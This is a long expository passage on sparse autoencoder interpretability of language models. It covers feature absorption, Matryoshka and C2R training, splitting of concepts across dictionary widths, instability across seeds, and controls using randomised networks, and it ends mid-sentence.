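A language model receives each token as a single unit, not as a string of letters, so it has to learn from text which letter a word starts with. After a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", Gemma 2 2B usually names the first letter of a new word correctly.

For each letter, the team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect the letter from the model's activation vector. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the tokens, tested them on the rest, and then looked for the latent whose encoder weights aligned most closely with each probe. One or two latents usually stood out, and a second way of choosing them gave almost the same results. The team repeated the search in more than 200 Gemma Scope autoencoders, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each.

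They graded latents and probes by F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. Precision (called specificity so far) is the share of a latent's firings that fall on the right words, and recall is the same as sensitivity. No autoencoder's first-letter latents matched the probes. When few latents were active per token (a low L0), the first-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, so they rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many right ones. When many were active, the pattern reversed. The best balance came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also varied by letter, and latents for rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest L0.

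One could object that the comparison is unfair because the probe was trained on labeled data and the autoencoder was not. Chanin and colleagues reply that a latent should behave as its examples would lead a reader to expect, and these latents look like first-letter detectors. The objection has some force if the comparison is used to judge the autoencoder as a method, but much less if it is used to test whether a latent's label is true. The probes also show that the model has the information needed to identify the words a latent misses, since a single direction in the same activation vector is enough to identify them.

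### The latent that missed "short"

Latent 6510, from an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, appears to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, so it must fire on at least about 68 per cent of S tokens, the recall needed for that score with perfect precision. In a prompt with several S words, it fired on all of them except "short".

Latent 1085 fired instead. It responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Its decoder direction is about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" probe as latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

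To test whether the model uses this contribution, the team then measured the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 on "short" lowered this margin by more than 6, and no other latent had nearly as large an effect. After they removed the part of 1085's decoder direction that lies along the probe, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore getting the letter from the "short" latent, which had absorbed the general latent's function for this word.

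The label "starts with S, except 'short'" may describe latent 6510 accurately, but a person would hardly recognise a list of arbitrary exceptions as a concept, and nobody could write the list from the latent's own examples. Other latents in the dictionary carry the information that "short" starts with S, so someone who relies on 6510 alone will miss it.

The gaps also affect attempts to edit the model. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and set the latent for a random new letter to its usual strength. With the best autoencoders, this often changed the model's answer substantially, which is good evidence that the latents matter for spelling. But these results were averages across words, and the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

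To measure how common absorption is, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for their first letter. If a letter has separate latents for its capital and lower-case forms, both count as main latents, so ordinary splitting doesn't inflate the figure. The team counted a word as absorbed only if one other latent had some alignment with the probe and a much larger effect on the spelling answer than any other latent. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

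This strict definition leaves out words for which two latents together take over the main latent's role, and words on which the main latent still fires faintly. It also stops working after about two-thirds of the model's layers, because it relies on switching latents off, and by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer. Even so, the team found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including some they trained themselves on small Llama and Qwen models. Rates were higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones.

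### Why training produces the gaps

Absorption lowers the training loss, and a simplified case shows by how much. Let s be the unit vector for "starts with S" and w the unit vector, at right angles to s, for everything else about the word "short". The activation vector for "short" is then s + w. For other S words, we ignore the rest of the meaning and write the activation vector as s.

A dictionary with separate latents for s and w reconstructs "short" perfectly by firing both at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2. A single latent with the decoder direction (s + w)/√2 can also reconstruct it perfectly by firing at strength √2, since √2 × (s + w)/√2 = s + w. This lowers the penalty to √2, or about 1.41.

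The saving depends on the general latent staying off for "short", which it does if its encoder weights are s − w. On an ordinary S word, the reading is s · (s − w) = 1. On "short", it is (s + w) · (s − w) = 1 − 1 = 0. The latent's decoder direction is still exactly s, so someone who inspected only that direction and the latent's strongest examples would not notice that it skips "short".

Training can also reach this arrangement gradually. If the "short" latent takes over a fraction δ of s, the general latent fires at only 1 − δ on "short", and the total penalty is

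(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

This falls continuously from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, so every small step towards absorption reduces the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result. *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to the TopK design, which has no such penalty but allows only k active latents per token. Absorption takes up one of those k places instead of the two that separate latents would need, and the autoencoder can use the spare place to reduce its error elsewhere.

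Chanin's team checked the explanation with artificial data made from four known directions. When the directions appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. The team then made one direction appear only when a more common one was present, as "short" appears only with "starts with S". The latent for the common direction stopped firing whenever the rarer one appeared. The other two directions, which were still independent, were unaffected.

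In a variation where the strength of the common direction varied slightly, absorption became partial. With both directions at full strength, the general latent fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when the common direction appeared alone. When the strength of the common direction dropped to 0.75, the latent did not fire. This makes weak firings harder to interpret, because one that looks like noise or a loose association can come from a text where the concept is fully present but another latent represents most of it.

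Absorption can also happen when the rarer property doesn't always imply the common one. In another test by the team, the rarer direction appeared without the common one 5 per cent of the time, and the general latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a LessWrong post, reports that absorption under these conditions depends on the strength of the sparsity penalty, and that forcing the encoder and decoder to use the same weights eliminates absorption in toy models. That fits the derivation above, in which the faulty latent needs s − w in its encoder and s in its decoder. Most autoencoders for language models use separate weights for the two.

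### Is spelling a special case?

The derivation needs only a narrow concept that implies a broad one, so it also applies beyond spelling, which is unusual because every word has a fixed first letter. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, gives the examples of India and Asia, and of pigs and mammals. Most categories that people use are nested in this way.

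Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) also report some direct evidence in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 latents, one fired consistently on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, its counterpart no longer fired on "Lily", which had a separate latent. The label "female words" would fit the examples of both latents about equally well.

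This single example from a tiny model doesn't show how often absorption affects ordinary concepts in large models. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the test to families of concepts as well as to first letters. But for many concepts that people care about, there is no reliable list of the texts that contain them, so an engineer who used one latent to detect harmful requests might never learn which ones it had missed.

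### New texts in the style of the old ones

Tian and colleagues did without an answer key by asking a language model to write new texts in the style of a latent's examples. This method doesn't require a description of the latent, so a bad description can't lower the score. In preliminary experiments, adding an automatically generated description to the request made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

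Of the 1,347 clear-looking latents in the study, 82 (about 6 per cent) missed at least half of their new texts, including eight that fired on none. The test may partly explain three of these eight failures, because some of the new texts began with the words meant to activate the latent, leaving no context before them.

In general, though, human judges who did not know where each text came from found the new texts nearly as convincing as real examples. They saw 62 new texts that had failed to activate a latent, and rated only one as unrelated to the latent's examples. At least one judge was a member of the team, but this is a small worry because the judges were blinded.

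Most latents in the study did well, but their interpretability scores correlated only weakly (0.24) with how well they did.

The 6 per cent figure also leaves out the 79 per cent of sampled latents that the team filtered out beforehand. Most of this loss seems to come from one rule. The team cut each example to the ten tokens on either side of the firing, and dropped any latent that no longer fired on at least 90 per cent of its shortened examples. In dictionaries of this width, that rule alone excluded nearly four-fifths of the latents it was applied to. The rule is sensible, since a short new text is not a fair test of a latent that needs a long passage. But the latents that remain are mostly for local patterns, which may be the easiest kind to get right. Nobody has measured whether the excluded latents are more or less reliable on long texts.

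The test can also miss small gaps. Suppose a latent fires on 95 per cent of the texts containing its concept and misses an arbitrary 5 per cent, as would be expected from absorption. The chance that ten new texts all avoid the gap, giving the latent a perfect score, is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The real chance may be higher, because the language model imitates examples that already lack the absorbed cases. Even a faint firing counts as a success, so partial absorption doesn't lower the score.

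Latents were less sensitive in wider dictionaries. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. Sensitivity was also lower in sparser dictionaries. Both trends match the first-letter results, although Tian's team did not test whether absorption was the cause. Wider dictionaries contain more rare latents, but adjusting for how often latents fire did not remove the decline with width. Changing the 90 per cent cutoff did not remove it either.

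### Training that keeps general latents whole

If the training objective causes absorption, a different objective might prevent it. The best-known attempt is the Matryoshka autoencoder. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents arranged in five nested dictionaries. The smallest contains the first 2,048 latents, the next contains the first 6,144, and so on. Each dictionary has to reconstruct the activation vector on its own, and the loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

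In the "short" example, suppose the general S latent is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes later. If the general latent stays off, the smallest dictionary can't reconstruct any part of "short", and its squared error is ‖s + w‖² = 2. If the general latent fires, the error is ‖w‖² = 1. A larger dictionary containing both latents can reconstruct the word perfectly in either case, so absorption now increases the total loss. This argument doesn't apply when the general and specific latents are in the same group, because each nested dictionary then contains both or neither.

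Bussmann and colleagues compared the method with BatchTopK, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over many tokens. Both kinds of dictionary were trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and had an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the activation vectors explained | 72% | 70% |

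Matryoshka training greatly reduced absorption with a small loss in reconstruction, although it took about 50 per cent longer. In the children's stories model, a Matryoshka dictionary with about 25,000 latents had a latent for female names without gaps, as well as separate latents for Lily and Sue.

Karvonen and colleagues also found that Matryoshka dictionaries had the least absorption of the seven designs they tested at a width of about 65,000, for L0 between 20 and 200. Absorption got worse with width in the other designs, but not in Matryoshka dictionaries. To cover every layer, the researchers replaced the test of switching latents off with a calculation of how much of the letter's direction each latent supplies. The new measure therefore doesn't directly show that the model relies on the absorbing latent.

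Low absorption scores can be misleading. In December 2024, they reported that the older ReLU design had less absorption than others, but after they improved its training, it had the most. They concluded that the earlier dictionaries had scored low because so many of their latents were dead and so couldn't absorb anything.

Matryoshka training does not solve the wider problem of sensitivity. In Tian and colleagues' comparison, the average sensitivity of Matryoshka dictionaries fell with width, as it did for the other designs. This suggests that the kind of absorption seen in first-letter latents is not the only reason latents miss texts. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the method as a strong candidate for large dictionaries that leaves some of the faults unfixed.

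Jin's team took another approach, called cross-sample consistency regularization (C2R). Ordinary sparsity penalties treat each token separately, so they can't account for a latent that fires on most S words but skips a few. C2R adds a penalty calculated over a whole batch of tokens. For each latent, it finds the other latent with the most similar decoder direction. It then takes the square root of the sum of each latent's squared activations across the batch, adds the two results, and multiplies the total by the squared cosine similarity of the two directions.

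Take a batch of 100 S words, five of them "short", and a dictionary with only the two latents from the derivation.

| | Separate latents for s and w | "Short" latent absorbs s |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparsity penalty | 95 + 5 × 2 = 105 | 95 + 5 × 1.41 ≈ 102.1 |
| Sum of the two lengths | √100 + √5 ≈ 12.2 | √95 + √10 ≈ 12.9 |
| Squared similarity of the directions | 0 | 0.5 |
| C2R penalty | 0 | about 6.5 |

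Unlike the ordinary penalty, which slightly encourages absorption, the new one discourages it. Jin and colleagues prove that the sum of lengths discourages absorption only under a certain condition, which held for 88 per cent of the absorbed pairs they checked in trained dictionaries. In most of the exceptions, the absorption was slight.

They added C2R to BatchTopK and trained each design five times on Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 100.

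| | BatchTopK | BatchTopK with C2R | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.191 | 0.066 | 0.036 |
| Reconstruction score, judged by the model's output | 0.9621 | 0.9628 | 0.9597 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.931 | 0.931 | 0.931 |

C2R removed about two-thirds of the absorption without harming reconstruction. Matryoshka removed more but made reconstruction slightly worse. Dead latents don't explain either improvement, since they made up less than 1 per cent of each dictionary. C2R also reduced absorption on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, where it lowered the rate from 0.147 to 0.041. Absorption can evidently vary a great deal between models, since on Qwen3 8B even plain BatchTopK had a rate below 0.01, which left little to remove.

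A stronger C2R penalty reduced absorption further but began to worsen reconstruction. The team also warns that the method may suppress real distinctions, because different concepts can have fairly similar directions. A penalty based on similarity alone cannot distinguish such a pair from a latent and its absorber.

BatchTopK's absorption rate was more than five times Matryoshka's, but their interpretability scores in the table are nearly identical. The usual automated score therefore would not have helped someone choose the dictionary with fewer gaps.

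## An Einstein latent that breaks into parts

In Gemma 2 2B, the latent for the word "short" also encoded that the word starts with S. Other narrow latents may carry general information in the same way. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines a latent in GPT-2 that fires on references to Albert Einstein. Its label is clear, but much of its decoder direction is a mixture of directions for things like science, fame and Germany.

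This bears on whether a clear latent is the only one for its concept. Leask's team calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a wide enough dictionary would be canonical.

### A second autoencoder trained on the first

Leask and colleagues trained a meta-autoencoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that learns from the decoder directions of another sparse autoencoder instead of from activation vectors. The original autoencoder had 49,152 latents for layer 8 of the smallest GPT-2 model, each with one decoder direction. The meta-autoencoder had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and used about four of them on average to reconstruct each direction.

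| Latent | Meta-latents active on its decoder direction |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | Science, fame, astronomy, Germany, electricity, an initial capital E |
| Rugby | Sports activities, an initial R, Ireland, sports leagues |
| Android | Mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

To test whether such lists are meaningful, the team gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 random latents, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The test was fairly easy because the four wrong answers were random latents, so "sports activities" alone would usually be enough to identify a latent for rugby.

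The meta-autoencoder also explained only 55 per cent of the variation in the decoder directions. Whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may lie in the remaining 45 per cent, so the list is only a partial description of the latent.

The list is consistent with the label "Einstein", because the label describes when the latent fires, whereas the meta-latents describe what it adds to the reconstruction. A latent could fire only on Einstein and still add information about Germany and physics, which are usually relevant when Einstein comes up. But the list casts doubt on other labels. If the Einstein latent carries some of the information that a person is German, then a "German" latent isn't the only source of that information, and switching it off would leave some of the information in place.

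In preliminary work in 2024, the team used meta-latents to edit what GPT-2 associates with cities. When they replaced the whole Tokyo latent with the Paris latent, the model's preferred answers for Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency all changed to those for Paris. When they edited meta-latents instead, they found a combination that changed the answers for Tokyo's language to French and its currency to the euro but left it in Japan. This suggests the parts can affect the output separately, but the test was informal and covered three cities, and the team was looking for a combination that worked.

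### How the latents change with width

Splitting makes it even harder to say that a concept has a single latent. Bricken's team found that wider dictionaries had more latents for base64 text in a one-layer model, and Templeton's team found the same for San Francisco in Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Concept | Narrow dictionary | Wider | Widest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 1 (width 512) | 3 (4,096) | Many more (16,384) |
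| San Francisco | 1 (about 1 million) | 2 (4 million) | 11 (34 million) |

Of the three base64 latents, one fired mostly on letters and one mostly on digits. It was unclear what the third fired on until Bricken's team noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. It fired on base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction the team had not been looking for. Splitting can therefore reveal patterns that are not visible in a dictionary with fewer latents.

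This also means that a latent's measured quality depends on the dictionary's width. For the same Claude model, one of the eleven San Francisco latents would probably show low sensitivity if tested on every text about the city, while the single latent in the narrowest dictionary might show much higher sensitivity.

Bricken's team conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of very specific latents, and that narrower dictionaries merge neighbouring latents from this set. Leask and colleagues found evidence for a different process, in which wide dictionaries combine simpler latents. In their illustration, a network represents three colours and three shapes. A narrow dictionary might have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A wider one might have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates one. With 20 colours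 and 30 shapes, representing them separately would take 50 latents and representing every combination would take 600, so only a wide dictionary has room for the combinations.

As with absorption, the combined latent lowers the sparsity penalty, and the reduction grows with the number of parts. If a concept has k properties, each with strength 1 and with directions at right angles, the penalty falls from k to √k, so with four properties it halves from 4 to 2. Training therefore favours an Einstein latent over a set of more general ones if the dictionary has room for it, whether or not the model itself represents Einstein as a unit.

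There is also no obvious point at which to stop widening the autoencoder. A commenter on *do sparse autoencoders find true features* pointed out that an autoencoder with unlimited width and data could achieve perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity, but would discard all the structure in the data.

### Comparing narrow and wide dictionaries

Only some of the new latents in a wider dictionary refine or combine old ones. Leask and colleagues separated these from the rest by moving latents between dictionaries, which they call stitching. They used eight GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries with 16,384 and 32,768.

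For GPT-2, the team compared each latent in a wider dictionary with its closest match in a narrower one, using the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. This is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. When the similarity was below about 0.7, adding the latent to the narrower dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so the latent added something new. When it was higher, adding the latent usually made the reconstruction worse, because the latent duplicated its closest match. The team could fix this by replacing the match with the new latent.

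Of the 1,536 latents in the second-narrowest dictionary, 657 (43 per cent) had no close match among the 768 in the narrowest. One of them fired on "make sure", and its nearest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. The narrower dictionary's squared error exceeded the wider one's by 0.77 where this latent was active and by 0.48 elsewhere. Templeton's team saw something similar in Claude, where the two wider dictionaries had latents for earthquakes but the narrowest had no comparable latent nearby.

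Narrow dictionaries therefore miss some concepts, and wide ones include latents that combine several. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a set of latents that is both complete and atomic, but they studied only two models and no dictionaries as wide as those trained on Claude.

The meta-latents are not obviously more fundamental either. Many closely resemble latents from an ordinary GPT-2 dictionary of similar width. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the nearest ones from ordinary dictionaries and retraining the encoder made reconstruction only slightly worse. So the parts of the Einstein latent are roughly what a small dictionary would have learned anyway, and an even smaller one might divide them differently.

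### Training the same autoencoder again

The latents an autoencoder learns depend on its width and also on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders, each with about 32,000 latents, on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order for both, but different seeds.

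The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair latents across two dictionaries in the way that gave the highest average similarity. They did this once with the encoder weights and once with the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of latents were shared. When the researchers compared dictionaries from nine seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent.

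Latents that appeared in more runs had higher interpretability scores on average, but some easily interpreted ones appeared in only one of the two runs. One of these, described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.87. The latent it was paired with in the other run's dictionary had a similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

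The overlap between runs depends heavily on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older ReLU design, and earlier studies of narrower ReLU dictionaries had reported that over 90 per cent of latents were shared. Overlap rose with longer training and fell with width. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should routinely measure consistency between runs, reports an average correlation of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable design choices. This is compatible with the lower figures, which measure the share of latents above a similarity cutoff rather than the average similarity.

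A larger experiment helps to explain which latents do not reappear from one training run to another. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95 per cent of runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 per cent. These figures show more stability than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because only the decoder directions had to match, and perhaps because the dictionaries had fewer latents.

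The unstable latents fired less often and tended to respond to spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their descriptions, compared with 11 per cent for stable latents. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, likewise reports that frequent, clear latents tend to be stable, though often fewer than half of all latents reappear.

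Longer training reduced the share of unstable latents, but about 8 per cent were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The ReLU design had almost no unstable latents, but it explained 83 per cent of the variation in the activation vectors, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Consistency between runs is therefore not enough to show that a dictionary is good.

The directions of unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the activation space, so these latents are not just noise. In a made-up example, a model stores the days of the week as seven points around a circle, and a dictionary has only three latents for them. One run might group Monday with Tuesday, and another might group Tuesday with Wednesday. Both could reconstruct the circle about equally well, and each latent could have a sensible label, but the labels would differ between runs.

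Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect in artificial data with 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They note that this shows one way instability can arise but doesn't show that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

### Training on less data

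The amount of training data also affects which latents an autoencoder learns. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with reference versions trained on 500 million tokens. They used the same strict definition of a shared latent as Paulo and Belrose. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training tokens | Shared with the reference, BatchTopK | Shared with the reference, ReLU |
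|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 25 million tokens, and automated interpretability scores sometimes fell with more data. A researcher relying on these two measures would not have noticed that most of the latents were different.

Even at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave the same partner for 67 per cent of BatchTopK latents, with no minimum similarity required. But such partners can have very different meanings. In one ReLU pair with moderate similarity, the small-sample latent responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with high similarity, both responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

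Even the strict figures may overstate the overlap. In two of the three example pairs, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from unrelated random weights. If the runs shared their starting weights, changing the seed as well as the data would probably reduce the overlap further.

### Latents that fire in groups

Some latents are hard to interpret without the others that fire alongside them. To find such groups, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom took the tokens on which either latent in a pair fired and measured the share on which both did. They linked the pairs with the highest shares and studied the resulting groups.

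In the first layer of GPT-2, eight latents formed a group for days of the week. Seven responded to one day each. The eighth also fired mainly on "Tuesday", but it had a second role. GPT-2 has different tokens for a word with and without a space in front, and when the eighth latent fired together with the latent for another day, it indicated that the space was missing. On "Monday" without a space, for example, it was about as active as the Monday latent. Someone reading the eighth latent's dashboard would probably label it "Tuesday" and see little sign of this second role.

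In a group of latents from Gemma 2 2B, the separate labels were more helpful. One latent fired on "of" in various phrases about quantity, another on "some of", and a third on "all of". The last two both fired on "many of", where the "some of" latent was stronger, and on "almost all of", where the "all of" latent was stronger. The dictionary did not need a separate latent for each quantity, and a reader could work out the combinations from the individual labels.

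These examples don't show how common such groups are, since Clarke and colleagues searched for ones they could interpret. They report that most latents in the groups still made sense individually, and that groups became smaller and rarer as dictionaries got wider. Having fewer and smaller groups may not be entirely an improvement, because a wider dictionary can replace several latents used together with one latent for the whole combination, as with the blue square.

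### Whose units are they?

On one reading of these results, dictionaries are like maps at different scales. A map of California can mark San Francisco with a single dot, a street plan can show its neighbourhoods, and both can be accurate. On this view, it is fine to speak of "the San Francisco latent" as long as the dictionary is specified. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that best suits the task. Bricken's team similarly suggested that a narrow dictionary could summarise a wider one.

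The other reading is that latents are not the model's own units. A researcher chooses the autoencoder's width and seed after the model is trained, so neither can change what the model computes. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide the activation space, not a universal list of the features the model uses.

The comparison with maps works well for width but less well for seeds, because two maps at the same scale should show the same cities. Runs that differ only in seed mostly share their common latents, but many of the rarer latents appear in only one run, and the second reading is more convincing for these rarer latents. Even a latent that appears in every run could be a product of the method, since every run is under the same training pressure to combine properties that occur together. Repeated training can show that a latent is not an accident of the seed,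 but only experiments on the model can show that the model uses it as a unit.

Some researchers have responded by building the relation between general and specific latents into the autoencoder. Matryoshka training does this loosely, by making the first latents reconstruct the input without the later ones. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further by assigning each specific latent, or child, to a more general parent and letting the child fire only when its parent does. During training, the method periodically moves dead child latents to parents that need more children.

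Two latents can fire together without being related. One parent in the study responded mainly to times, such as "today" and "morning", but it also fired weakly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for political words looked like its child. To rule out such cases, the team trained a linear probe to detect when the child fires, then checked whether both latents' decoder directions were among the five closest to the probe's direction.

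On GPT-2, Tree autoencoders had substantially more passing pairs than the other designs. They roughly matched Matryoshka autoencoders on absorption and splitting, did slightly worse at avoiding combinations, and reconstructed the activation vectors better. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that many latents were dead and that some parents and children were still unrelated.

A tree also gives each latent only one parent. This works better for the neighbourhoods of San Francisco than for Einstein, who belongs under scientists, Germans and famous people. Bricken's team had already found that latents can merge as well as split when a dictionary gets wider, so the relations between them are more complicated than a tree.

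## Latents from untrained networks and random directions

A latent that reappears in every training run could still reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the language model learned. Words recur, for example, and recipes share a vocabulary that differs from that of computer code. An autoencoder might find such patterns in the activations of a model that had learned nothing. To check, researchers can randomize the language model's weights and train an autoencoder on its activations as usual, or leave the model unchanged and fix some of the autoencoder's parameters at random values.

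### A one-layer model with shuffled weights

In 2023, Bricken's team randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model. The shuffled model has the same weight values as the trained one, but in different positions, so any difference between the two models' latents must come from how training arranged the weights.

An autoencoder trained on the shuffled model still produced many latents with an obvious meaning, but each of these responded to a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. Other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code or the typesetting language LaTeX, and the team could not find interpretations of them that made much sense. They concluded that training gives a model's activity a richer structure than the text alone would.

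That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on an informal check. Jermyn's blinded ratings covered only the trained model, and the team gave no scores for the shuffled one. Single-token latents don't distinguish the two models, because the trained model's narrowest dictionary also had many of them. The models differed in whether any latents beyond the single-token ones made sense.

### Similar scores for trained and random transformers

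Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on a much larger scale in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each.

| Version | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Step 0 | They used the model as it was before any training |
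| Randomised, including embeddings | They replaced every weight with a random number, matching the average and spread of the trained weights in each matrix |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) and the output weights |
| Control | They kept the trained weights but fed in fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding |

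In the control, the word "papers" gets a different vector each time it appears, so a latent has nothing consistent to respond to. In the other versions, each word always has the same input vector, even if that vector is random.

For each version, Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on up to about two dozen layers, with 32 latents active per token. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe them and to score the descriptions by fuzzing. The random versions scored far closer to the trained model than to the control, which scored poorly. They found the same similarity in models of every size they tested, with detection as well as fuzzing, and with autoencoders trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million.

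The automated score was also insensitive to the quality of the autoencoder. On the billion-parameter model, the team trained a very small dictionary that allowed only four active latents per token. It reconstructed the model's activity clearly worse than the standard dictionary did, but its interpretability scores were similar.

A random sample of latents from the largest model helps explain the scores. In the untrained version, a latent from layer 12 fired on the word "trainers", whether it meant tennis coaches, medical training equipment or Asics shoes. Another fired on "papers" in passages about sandpaper, student essays and vehicle documents. In a fully randomised version, a latent from layer 20 fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

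These latents are consistent, and an accurate description of one would be easy to write and would score well. But the labelling model's descriptions were sometimes inaccurate. For example, it wrongly described the "Stark" latent as nouns for people or entities with authority over something, which sounds like an abstract concept.

The trained model's examples were not all better. One latent fired on "Development" in the names of economic development bodies, and its label mentioned economic concepts, growth and progress. Three top examples are too few to tell whether it would also fire on "child development". If it did, it would be another latent that responds to a single word and has a label that overstates what it detects. A different trained latent fired on a jumble that included "in JDK" and parts of a file path.

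### How many words a latent covers

Heap's team suspected that latents from random networks were simpler, so they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Let p(t) be the share of a latent's total activation, in its top examples, that falls on token t. The entropy of the latent is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally on the seven days of the week has an entropy of log₂ 7, or about 2.8.

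In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. It tended to stay low in the random versions. The control had the highest entropy because its latents fired on unrelated tokens, so high entropy suggests that a latent is abstract only if the latent also has an accurate description.

For the largest model, the team plotted the two measures against each other, with one point per latent. In the random versions, latents that covered more tokens tended to have less accurate descriptions. This trend was weaker in the trained model, where some latents covered many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. These latents are the best candidates for something the model learned.

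However, entropy fails to identify some learned latents. A latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" depends on context, but its entropy is 0, the same as that of a latent that fires on every "stop". A better test for such cases would use the same word in different senses. If a latent fires on "trainers" when the word means shoes but not when it means coaches, it is responding to more than the word itself.

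The findings from 2023 and 2025 are therefore compatible. In both studies, untrained networks produced readable latents, mostly about single tokens. Bricken's team set these aside and asked whether the remaining latents made sense. The automated score counts every latent equally, and a description like "the word 'papers'" is very easy to apply. An average over 100 latents can therefore be the same whether they represent single words or more abstract ideas.

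The two studies also examined different parts of the network. Bricken's autoencoder used the outputs of neurons, whereas Heap's used the residual stream, the running total of the token's embedding and each layer's output. The current token may be easier to identify from that total, even in the later layers of a random network.

Heap and colleagues narrowed their paper's claim as they revised it. The original title, *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, could suggest that the method finds meaning where there is none. By the time they presented the paper at the ICLR conference in 2026, its title was about the metrics. They now call the common measures "useful but insufficient proxies" and recommend routine comparisons with randomised models, along with measures of abstractness.

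### Why a random network preserves patterns in text

Suppose the vectors entering a network are sparse mixtures of some underlying properties, such as which word is present. If z lists the strengths of the properties and D holds their directions, an input vector is

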